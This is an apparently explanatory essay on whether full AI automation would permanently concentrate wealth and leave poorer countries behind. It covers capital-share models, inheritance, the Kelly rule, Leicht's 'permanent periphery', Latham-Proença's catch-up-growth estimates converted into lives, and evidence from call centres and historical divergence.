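The owners of AI refusing to share would not necessarily exclude other people permanently, because poor families and poor countries have often become richer by working and saving, without anyone's generosity. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would prevent this. They expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs, unless governments redistribute.

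In their essay, Trammell and Patel think that Piketty's theory of inequality will probably hold in the future, although they think it was wrong about the past. Piketty held that inequality grows from one generation to the next, because the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

### Why accumulation used to limit itself

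If all owners invest faster, their combined income can end up lower, as with Trammell and Patel's oases, because each machine that needs workers brings in less income as the number of machines grows. Capital's share of income then falls.

A standard formula shows when this happens. It assumes competitive markets and an elasticity of substitution, σ, that stays the same however much capital there is:

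capital income / labour income = B × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and B a constant that depends on technology. As capital accumulates, its share falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and rises if σ is above 1.

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income and then grows 100-fold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same.

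| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40 times |
| Unlimited | 98% | 34 times | Unchanged | 100 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, owners with a hundred times as many machines earn 98% less income, while wages more than double. At an elasticity of 2, wages still rise, but owners' income rises far more. If substitution is unlimited, owners' income rises in proportion to their machines and wages don't rise at all. Full automation would push the economy towards this last case.

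An elasticity above 1 doesn't guarantee that accumulation continues for ever. At an elasticity of 2, the return on each machine falls towards a third of its original level, but never below it. Albrecht suggested that investors in fast-ageing AI hardware might need a return of 33% a year. If so, machines would have to initially earn about 100% a year for owners to keep adding them indefinitely.

The evidence suggests that the elasticity has so far been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found American firms do not easily replace workers with capital. They also note that among countries using the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

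Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that people have been the bottleneck. By contrast, in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

These findings are evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but they can't show what would happen once machines can do everything, because no country has had such machines.

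### How far incomes could diverge

Capital's share of income matters because wealth in America is much more unequal than income, and stock ownership is even more unequal. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

Many others own little besides a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to be a poor investment. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or, in a city, from being near other people. Both sources of value would matter less after full automation, and the very rich would be more likely to bid for a beautiful beach than for a bungalow in Kansas City.

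Trammell and Patel think income inequality would settle at a high level if everyone saved the same proportion of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. They use a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration, not an estimate. A country would have that Gini if 5% of its people shared all the income equally and the rest received nothing.

They expect the gap to keep widening, because people don't save equally. Take two families whose capital earns 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 10%. If they start with equal wealth, the thriftier family is 33 times as rich as the other after 50 years. If it also earns 22% instead of 20%, it is 71 times as rich.

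Saving could help the poor as well. A family that reinvested 90% of its returns would overtake one that started 1,000 times richer but reinvested only half, in about a century. But a family with $10,000 would earn $2,000 in the first year and have to live on $200 of it. Saving could therefore lift people out of exclusion only if they had something else to live on and saved a larger share of their returns than the rich did. In the past, the rich have saved a larger share of their income than the poor.

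Returns may differ too, because the best investments are often closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel link the rise to intangible assets, such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. They add that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to go public to raise the small amount of capital everyone else held.

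Trammell has since played down this part of the argument. In a 2026 conversation with Imas on Patel's podcast, he said that, excluding tiny companies, private companies account for well under 20% of the market value of American companies. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before too long, and guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier.

If he is right, small investors could keep pace with the average, and even modest savings would grow large. At 20% a year, $10,000 becomes about $2.4 million after 30 years. Its owner would still be proportionally as far behind an equally thrifty billionaire as before, but would hardly be poor. People with no savings would be the ones at risk of absolute poverty.

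### Why fortunes would stop changing hands

Most people can now build some wealth of their own by saving part of their wages when they are young, and they live on those savings in old age. Trammell and Patel expect that without wages, children's wealth would depend on how much their parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. If parents lived much longer and kept their money until they died, a person might spend decades with very little and then become enormously rich in old age.

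New companies also create new fortunes. They take customers from older firms, and their founders and early employees collect much of the gain. If AI systems start and run the companies, that gain goes to whoever owns those systems.

Laine had argued, in the essay that Alexander answered, that money will matter more when it can buy talent directly. In Laine's view, money is surprisingly bad at buying talent because talent is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and the most gifted people often care about things besides pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it.

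AI would remove these obstacles. A company could copy a brilliant AI engineer as many times as it could afford, and an investment fund could launch hundreds of start-ups without finding a single human founder. Laine concludes that rich people will get results from their money more easily, while people without money will find it harder to achieve anything exceptional.

Laine doesn't predict poverty. Laine's best outcome resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on income from machines but people's standing depends on what their families owned or did before AGI. The argument assumes that spending more keeps buying better results. If a $10,000 budget bought nearly as good an AI founder as a $10 billion budget, cheap talent would help newcomers more than billionaires.

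Heirs and foundations have also broken up fortunes by spending them. Under full automation, a family that spent its capital could not go back to work to rebuild it. Trammell and Patel expect families who foresee this to put more wealth into trusts that pay out slowly. AI might also make it easier to bind later generations to a plan. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. This stops a foundation that earns 5% from growing, but one that earned 30% would still grow by about 25% a year.

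Some fortunes shrank because their owners invested badly. Patel notes that before index funds, heirs had no easy way to own a share of the whole economy and could miss the few companies that created most of the value. Good AI advice would prevent many such mistakes, but investors would still have to decide how much risk to take.

Suppose an investment triples the stake in half of all years and wipes it out in the other half. Someone who bets everything each year will soon be ruined. Someone who bets a quarter of their wealth each time grows it by about 6% a year in the long run, while someone who bets 1% gains only about 0.5%. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, the best bet is a quarter.

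Trammell and Patel explain that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule eventually own almost everything. They expect the long-run owners to be those who start rich, save most, take this level of risk and commit their heirs to doing the same. The result holds over an unlimited period, so we can't infer from it whether concentration would take decades or millennia.

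In the conversation with Trammell and Patel, Imas doubted that rich people would go on accumulating so single-mindedly, because industrial magnates have often wanted admiration as well as money, and have spent fortunes on libraries and other things. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth, even if most rich people behaved as Imas expects. Someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore space, would save more than people who feel they have enough, and would eventually own most of the wealth.

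### Whether people would still pay for human work

A bigger weakness in the case for permanent exclusion is that customers might still insist on a human singer or nurse even if machines can do everything. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high.

Suppose people buy machine-made goods, K, and human performances, L, and get satisfaction *u* from them:

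u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human performances only one. If L stays at 1, people spend 9% of their money on performances when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. This share rises because people tire of machine-made goods so quickly that the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

Trammell doesn't think this will happen, because the example leaves out new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Likewise, Americans now drink far more soda than they did in 1940, but the original Coca-Cola's share of soda sales has fallen from over 50% to under 20%, as companies have brought out other drinks.

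He adds that human services take up customers' time. People might skip even a free concert because they could spend the evening on something machines had made more enjoyable. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in those industries for less than 0.6%.

Imas objects that concerts are the wrong comparison. AI might do nearly all of a doctor's work, but patients might still pay for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. In one of his experiments, buyers offered much more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by AI. They offered much less for the human print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI print. The experiment suggests that people value a connection with the artist, but offers for one print can't show how much of a far larger income people would spend on human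 work, and Imas himself says economists lack the data.

Trammell grants that labour might keep a substantial share of income, but expects that share to fall towards zero. He adds that a share below 5%, or a larger one that went mostly to a few star entertainers, would have much the same effect on who holds influence as a share of zero. Wages could still rise in absolute terms, and in the simplest models they do. In the future Trammell expects, a worker might therefore earn much more than today and still have almost no chance of catching up with people who own capital.

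### Leicht's "permanent periphery"

Trammell and Patel expect something similar between countries. Under full automation, average incomes would stay roughly in proportion to each country's starting capital per person, because poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up. Natural resources would help a few of them, but only about 5% of world income currently goes to resource owners.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion by looking at politics and trade. He thinks the wrong people are worried about a permanent underclass. Engineers in San Francisco own shares in AI companies and live in an unusually dynamic job market, while 193 countries have no leading AI developer to tax or regulate.

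In his view, even Americans who own no AI shares are better protected than foreigners. They elect a government that can tax AI companies, take them over or halt their work, and that has the final say over which customers American developers serve. A clerk in Ohio who loses her job to an American model can vote for politicians who promise to tax its maker, but a clerk in Manila cannot. Revenue from AI also adds to the American tax base, and Americans who lose their jobs can look for others in a large domestic market.

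Leicht points to events in 2026 as evidence that access to AI can no longer be taken for granted. Anthropic limited the initial release of its Claude Mythos model to a list that included no foreign firms or governments. When the company planned to widen access, the American government intervened, citing security and scarce computing power. An executive order later gave the government up to 30 days' exclusive use of new models before their public release. The administration also used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 around the world.

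By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start in using the most capable model. Leicht thinks such a lead could compound as models become more useful in research and manufacturing. It matters most where AI systems compete directly, as in cyber defence or financial trading. A bank's defences, for example, need to be as good as its attackers' AI.

Other countries could narrow the gap if developers kept publishing open models, which anyone can run. Imas said that if open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, everyone will have AGI within months of its arrival. Leicht doubts that open models will stay that close, because the cost of computing power is rising and Chinese firms seem to be retreating from open releases.

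Countries on Leicht's periphery keep productive workforces and industries, and trade brings them some of the benefits of AI, so they do not become poorer. Suppose such a country starts out as rich as the leading economy and grows by 3% a year, while the leader grows by 15%. After 30 years, its average income has more than doubled but is less than 4% of the leader's. Japanese machines and Milanese suits might still sell abroad, but the income from them would buy a shrinking share of what the leading economy produced.

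The same gap causes the loss of influence. A country so small relative to the leader could not match its army or industry and would have little to offer in negotiations. Leicht compares it to an 18th-century society that kept improving its sailing ships while others industrialised, and that could have been content with its progress until steel-hulled steamships arrived.

He is mainly concerned with "middle powers", such as European countries and Japan, and fears that their own policies will cause this. A government might require its agencies and firms to use inferior domestic AI. Those firms would then struggle against foreign competitors, so the government would have to protect them too, and each added protection would make reopening the market more painful. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest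 of the world, whereas a country sheltering from AI would probably be growing more slowly.

Leicht's periphery is therefore easier to escape than Trammell and Patel's. Middle powers could offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. They could also specialise in things an AI economy needs, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips. Leicht admits that none of these advantages lasts for ever, and that low-income countries usually have less to bargain with.

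Even a country with excellent access to AI could lose ownership of its economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) finds that countries importing AI face a shrinking tax base and a gradual transfer of capital to foreign owners. A wealth tax on residents can't reach those owners. If a Kenyan insurer replaced its staff with a foreign AI service, Kenya would lose the income tax on their wages, and a tax on wealthy Kenyans would not apply to the foreign company's shareholders.

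### What the conclusions depend on

Under full automation, capital's share of income can approach 100% no matter who owns the machines. A state that owned every robot could pay the proceeds equally to its citizens, and labour's share would still be close to zero. For today's rich families to stay ahead, their property must also be secure, and they must save and invest at least as well as everyone else.

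Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's assumptions lead to extreme inequality, but he doubts that human property claims would survive. He adds that if AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than any person. They might then end up with nearly all the capital, which would exclude the heirs of today's billionaires along with everyone else.

Trammell and Patel's forecast also assumes that governments don't redistribute, although they recommend a global progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. But sharing out wealth once would not be enough, because the two families in the earlier example started with equal wealth, and after 50 years one was 33 times as rich as the other.

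Leicht's argument requires only a lasting American lead in a technology other countries can't do without, not full automation. Payments from the United States could make people on the periphery richer, but their governments would still depend on American decisions about who may use the best models.

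## The view that even a temporary gap would be a catastrophe

A fixed lag in years produces a larger gap in income when growth speeds up. Suppose a poor country reaches each level of income ten years after a rich one. If both grow by 2% a year, the rich country is about 1.22 times as rich as the poor one (1.02^10). If both grow by 18%, it is about 5.2 times as rich (1.18^10). The Coefficient Giving post on catch-up growth compares this to the Tour de France, where a rider who is 30 seconds behind trails by many more metres on a descent than on the flat.

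In his post, Latham-Proença counts the poorer years as a loss even if the gap later closes, so his argument doesn't depend on exclusion being permanent.

### How the model works

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks, welding joints and filing taxes. Either people or machines do each task, and total output is:

Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

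Here *f* is the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the stock of machines, *L* the number of workers and *A* their productivity. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^f, which is 1.23 if machines do 30% of tasks, 1.87 if they do 90%, and 2 if they do everything. As *f* rises, the shortage of workers limits investors less, so growth speeds up.

Machines get steadily cheaper, and firms automate a task once a machine can do it for less than a person. Tasks vary in difficulty, so automation follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly with the easiest tasks, speeding up, and slowing again when only the hardest remain. In the central scenario, frontier economies take 15 years to automate everything, and their annual growth rises from 2% to 18%.

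Developing countries follow the same curve ten years later. They start with an average income of $4,200 and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI. The effect of the delay is the difference between two scenarios for these countries, one in which the AI boost arrives immediately and one in which it arrives ten years late.

| Years since the takeoff began | Growth without the delay | Growth with the delay | Ratio of the two incomes |
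|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

The final ratio is e^(0.16 × 10), where 0.16 is the growth that AI adds each year. It differs from 5.2 because it includes only that added growth, compounded continuously. The gap stops widening after year 25, but nothing in the model closes it.

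By then the average income would be about $108,000 without the delay and $22,000 with it. Even the delayed countries would be five times as rich as they are now, so this would be a catastrophe only compared with what they could have had.

### Why poorer countries would automate later

The Coefficient Giving post gives four reasons for the delay. One is that AI is better at office work than at physical work, and rich countries do more office work. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study for the IMF, estimates that nearly 80% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to existing AI, compared with about 45% in Europe and the Americas.

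Robots and self-driving trucks are also expensive, and borrowers in poor countries pay higher interest. If investors move their money to the booming frontier economies, loans elsewhere will cost even more.

Employers have less reason to automate where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker might cost $2,000, the same robot would lose the employer $48,000.

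Finally, machines need infrastructure and skilled people to be useful. A Chinese car plant can add a new robot to its production line, but Zambia would first have to build the plant and find reliable electricity and skilled managers.

The model leaves out the mix of office and physical work, and combines the other three reasons in one rule:

D = h × log₂(R)

*D* is the lag in years, and *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve. *R* is the poorer country's cost disadvantage, which is its ratio of machine costs to labour costs divided by the same ratio at the frontier. If *R* is 10, machines must become ten times cheaper before firms there automate a task that frontier firms have just automated. That takes about 3.3 halvings, or about ten years if costs halve every three years.

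In the robot example, the wage gap alone would make *R* 32.5 and the lag 15 years. Latham-Proença thinks the true disadvantage is smaller than the wage gap, because a Malawian accountant who earns a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's pay may also process fewer accounts.

Faster progress shortens the lag as well as the takeoff. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the takeoff would last 7.5 years, the lag would last five, and the final income ratio would be 2.2 instead of 4.95. A very fast takeoff is therefore hard to combine with a very long lag, unless the lag comes from a constraint that cheaper machines don't fix, such as power supply.

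### How long earlier technologies took to spread

The main evidence for the ten-year lag comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which traces the spread of 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, across 139 countries. The paper fits curves of the same shape to each technology's spread in each country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people used it less once it had arrived.

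On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. The average delay fell from 130 years for spindles to six for the internet, and it shrank faster outside the West than within it. But countries increasingly differed in how intensively they used technologies, and Comin and Mestieri think this explains why incomes kept diverging in the twentieth century. Over the whole period, non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

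These lags are measured from invention, but the model's input is the gap between fast and slow countries. Latham-Proença therefore takes the difference between the lags at the 10th and 90th percentiles of countries. The table shows the same calculation for three technologies that he doesn't use.

| Technology | Lag at the 10th percentile | Lag at the 90th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
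| Internet | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Personal computers | 11 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 19 years | 8 years |
| Oxygen furnaces for steel | 5 years | 24 years | 19 years |
| Tractors | 24 years | 69 years | 45 years |
| Electricity | 16 years | 71 years | 55 years |

He starts from the lag of six to eight years for digital technologies and adds a few years to account for less intensive use. But his scenario depends on robots and factories, which may spread more like steel furnaces than like phones. Lags have shortened since electricity arrived, so 55 years is probably too long, but ten may well be too short. He says he considers a lag of 15 or 20 years a serious possibility.

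### Converting income into lives

The post's most striking figures are measured in lives and come from Coefficient Giving's method for comparing grants, which *Cost-Effectiveness* describes. The method assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. It measures benefits in "Coefficient Giving dollars" (CG$), each worth as much as one extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Raising anyone's income by 1% for a year is therefore worth CG$500.

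A year of healthy life counts as CG$100,000, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%. Latham-Proença assumes 33 healthy years per life saved, so saving a life counts as CG$3.3 million.

In the central scenario, the delay costs the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China CG$6.14 quadrillion over 25 years, equivalent to 1.86 billion lives at CG$3.3 million per life. No country could adopt AI without any lag, so the value of shortening the lag is a more useful figure. Reducing it from ten years to nine would be worth 115 million lives, or $42.6 trillion in present-value income, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

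These figures are equivalents, not predictions of deaths, and they depend heavily on how lost income is converted into lost life. On this scale, living for a year on a fifth of the income someone could have had is 80% as bad as losing a year of healthy life. At the end of the central scenario, that means living on $22,000 instead of $108,000, and few people on $22,000 would think they had lost so much. The result also depends on whether a given percentage increase in income matters as much at high incomes as at low ones.

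Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, based the exchange rate on studies of how people trade income against the risk of death. In one survey, poor families in Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. Estimates elsewhere ranged from 0.62 years of income in rural Bangladesh to about seven in China. The organisation chose two years. Using seven would reduce the figure of 1.86 billion lives to about 530 million, while using 0.62 would raise it to 6 billion, more people than the scenario starts with.

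The same method makes today's inequality look catastrophic. If people in these countries had the world average income of about $16,000 instead of $4,200, the gain would be worth about 110 million lives every year. On this measure, the gap from AI would be a larger version of an existing disaster. The main difference is that governments and donors could still prevent some of the AI gap.

### Lower growth and partial automation

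Latham-Proença tests his estimate by changing one assumption at a time. The table converts his results into lives at CG$3.3 million each.

| Assumption changed | Final income ratio | Equivalent lives over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None (central scenario) | 4.95 | 1.86 billion |
| Growth reaches 10% | 2.2 | 0.96 billion |
| Growth reaches 30% | 16.4 | 3.2 billion |
| Machines take over half of people's tasks | 1.8 | 0.69 billion |
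| Machines take over three-quarters | 2.7 | 1.2 billion |
| Takeoff lasts 30 years | 4.95, after 40 years | 0.74 billion |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 | 1.1 billion |
| Lag of 20 years | 24.5, after 35 years | 2.3 billion |

The 18% growth rate comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). In their simulations, each dollar's worth of machines eventually produces 50 cents of output each year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and people invest 56% of what the economy produces. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. If people invested 25% instead, growth would be 2.5%. Korinek and Suh also find that a fixed supply of something like minerals could slow growth and eventually lead to stagnation. Latham-Proença notes, however, that automated research could push growth well above 18%.

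Many forecasters expect far less. The Coefficient Giving post cites a survey in which AI experts forecast growth of about 5% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. With a ten-year lag, that would make the final income ratio about 1.35. Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over a decade if countries adopt it quickly. Under current conditions, they expect it to raise productivity by only 0.2%. If 5.4 billion people missed a 4% gain for one year, the loss would still equal 3.3 million lives by this method. That is enormous by the standards of aid programmes, but only about 3% of the 115 million in the central scenario.

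### Objections and replies

In the Coefficient Giving post, Latham-Proença tells sceptics who think the takeoff will never come that people who expected rapid AI progress have made better predictions over the past five years. That record supports taking the scenario seriously, but predicting what AI can do is easier than predicting how fast economies will grow.

He concedes more to people who doubt that robots will automate physical work. If robots don't, growth levels off sooner, and poor countries with many young workers can specialise in the work that machines can't do. He accepts that his argument would then matter much less.

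AI itself might shorten the lag, for example by doing the work of the chemical engineers that a Nigerian plant can't find. He hopes so, but doubts this would outweigh expensive loans and unreliable electricity. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* discusses other constraints on poor countries, including disease, poor soils and elites who benefit from bad government. An AI engineer would not obviously remove any of these.

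Trade could help too, because booming economies would buy more minerals and energy and send more tourists. But robots would compete with Ethiopia's garment factories. Strict regulation might slow automation in rich countries, though he expects rivalry between the United States, China and Europe to limit such regulation. Cheap imports would not make income irrelevant, since people with more money could still buy more of them.

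Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, thinks the model is too optimistic. Many countries never completed earlier technological transitions, and the few that caught up usually began with low-wage exports, which AI could now undercut. Latham-Proença agrees that poorer countries may never get the full boost, and points out that this would make the loss larger.

Others might see the gap as a brief stage on the way to a much richer world. He replies that it might never close, or might grow without limit if the boost keeps increasing. If the boost fades instead, poorer countries will keep growing quickly after the leaders have slowed, and the gap will close. He accepts the objection only if poorer countries grow faster than the leaders while growth stays high everywhere. Even then he may be conceding too much, because his estimate stops at year 25, so a gap that began to close in year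 26 would leave the 1.86 billion figure unchanged.

The argument also implies that delaying AI itself would be harmful. If frontier countries paused for a year, poor countries would get the boost a year later too, which would do them roughly as much harm as adding a year to the lag. To support a pause, someone who accepts the estimate would need to think it reduced a comparably large danger. Latham-Proença ranks preventing AI catastrophes above speeding up catch-up growth, which he thinks might be the second most important task for human welfare.

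## Whether lagging countries would catch up

An income gap between two countries closes only if the poorer one grows faster for a long time. Over most of the past two centuries, poor countries on the whole grew more slowly than rich ones.

### Incomes since the Industrial Revolution

In *Divergence, Big Time*, Pritchett (1997) estimated how far incomes had diverged since 1870. He had no figures from that year for most poor countries, so he worked out how low their incomes could have been. He set the minimum at $250 a year per person, in 1985 prices and adjusted for local purchasing power, because a poorer population would have been too unhealthy to grow. American incomes rose nearly fivefold between 1870 and 1960. Ethiopia's average income in 1960 was $257, so if it had grown as fast as America's, it would have been about $54 in 1870. Nobody could have survived on that, so Ethiopia must have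 fallen far behind.

By this method, the richest country was 8.7 times as rich as the poorest in 1870, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45 times in 1990. The gap between typical countries also widened, but by less. Today's rich countries had about 2.4 times the average income of the rest in 1870 and 4.5 times in 1990.

The ratio between the richest and poorest countries also depends heavily on events in one very poor country. *Has the Gap Between the Rich and the Poor Worldwide Grown Larger* (Wolfe, 2004) cites the historian Angus Maddison's estimates that the ratio was 5 in 1820, 13 in 1913 and 33 in 1950. By 2004 it had passed 100, partly because of constant warfare in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

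Some countries caught up. Japan was the poorest of 17 now-rich countries in 1870, and South Korea's income per person grew by 6.9% a year between 1960 and 1992. But of 108 developing countries that Pritchett examined, only 11 grew faster than 4.2% a year between 1960 and 1990, while 16 became poorer. The economists Dowrick and DeLong describe past convergence as limited to certain places and periods. Between the world wars, for example, Argentina seemed to be closing the gap, but its income per person grew by only 0.1% a year between 1980 and 1994.

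According to Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*, rich countries grew faster than poor ones for 200 years, but the trend has reversed over the past three decades. Pritchett's figures already show the change in the two most populous countries. Between 1980 and 1994, income per person grew by 6.5% a year in China and 3.1% in India, compared with 1.5% in rich countries.

Developing countries still seem to be catching up, though not all of them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts potential growth in the 2020s, before any boost from AI, at 4.1% a year in developing countries and 1.2% in advanced ones. The World Bank also warns that development progress has slowed to its weakest pace in 75 years.

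The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, forecasts economic growth of 6.8% a year in South Asia and 4.3% in sub-Saharan Africa. Africa's population is growing by roughly 2.5% a year, so income per person there would rise by less than 2%, not much faster than it has in rich countries over the long run.

### Why catch-up might depend on cheap labour

East Asian countries caught up largely by exporting goods made with a lot of cheap labour. The exports brought in foreign currency and tax revenue, and the factories gave people jobs and new skills. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which it did best at the time. The country built up industry instead and gradually moved on to more complex products.

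*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could close the route to development through manufacturing exports. If a machine can sew a shirt for less than a garment worker in Dhaka earns, the manufacturer may as well put the factory near its customers. A country with nothing else to export then loses its first step into industry.

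They think poor countries may also find AI harder to learn than earlier technologies. Governments paid for much of the research behind those technologies, so other countries could study it. Private companies own much of the knowledge and data behind AI.

In their model, the world makes its goods with capital, *K*, and labour, *L*:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

The exponent α is capital's share of income. The poor country owns no capital and sells only the products of its labour, so its income rises and falls with wages. A new technology then lets producers use more capital and less labour, which raises α.

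Suppose a new technology raises capital's share of income, α, from a third to a half. Labour's share falls by a quarter, but output grows because producers use a better method. Producers adopt the technology only once capital per worker passes a break-even level, so whether the poor country gains depends on how much capital the world already has.

| Capital per worker, relative to break-even | Change in world output | Change in the poor country's income |
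|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +12% | −16% |
| 10 times | +47% | +10% |

The losses in the first row might not last. Higher returns encourage owners to build more machines, and in this simple model the extra machines eventually leave workers better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers may not recover if production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals. The owners of that resource may then take more than the total gain, leaving wages permanently lower. If machines can replace workers without limit, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the resource owners.

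A copper exporter might therefore prosper while a garment exporter stagnated. But AI could also hurt resource exporters by helping producers use less oil or metal. Countries that buy their food with export earnings are the most exposed. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that wages there could fall below what people need to survive.

If the argument is right, one way of catching up that has worked before could stop working, but others might still work. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using AI to raise productivity in farming and services. They also note that in the late 1960s the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that Asia would never develop.

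### What has happened to call centres

Call centres are an early test, because they sell cheap labour to foreign customers and AI can already do some of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier.

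In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Outsourced office work and information technology employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (June 2026) cites an industry association's count of 1.68 million full-time employees in contact centres and related services, up 4%. Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (July 2026) reports that revenue from exported services was still rising but job growth was slowing.

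AI may be helping the Philippines win work from other countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The magazine also cites older research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. A bank might, for instance, replace ten American agents with an AI system and four Filipinos. Total employment would fall, but Philippine employment would rise. Philippine employment could keep rising this way only while there was still work to move and that work still required people alongside AI.

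Other evidence on outsourcing is mixed. According to the World Bank, jobs outsourced to developing countries on a large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, mostly in occupations that AI can easily replace. It also cites studies that found no measurable effect, and others suggesting that AI could increase outsourcing. In India and China, generative AI has reduced job advertisements, especially for entry-level office workers.

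Most workers in poor countries are less exposed to AI for now than workers in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Employment in developing countries has even grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

Manufacturing for export hasn't disappeared either. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. After decades of assembling and making chips, Malaysia produced its first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. South Korea once moved from simple goods to complex ones in much the same way. So far, then, cheap labour has kept most of its value. But these industries still need people, so their success is weak evidence of what would happen under full automation.

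### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, MacAskill's colleague at Forethought, asks whether the leading country could grow fast enough to make all others economically insignificant. He describes the paper as speculative.

After full automation, a country could spend its output on more robots and AI systems, which would produce still more output. Davidson argues that growth would then keep accelerating, and that larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He uses this equation:

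Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

*Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is the time elapsed, and *k* is a constant. A country's growth rate is *k* times its current output. If *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they initially grow by 2% and 1% per period.

| Period | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
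| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in period 50, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

The smaller country still gets richer. It follows the same path as the larger one, 50 periods later, and reaches an output of 10 in period 90. If growth stopped at some ceiling, the smaller country would eventually reach it too.

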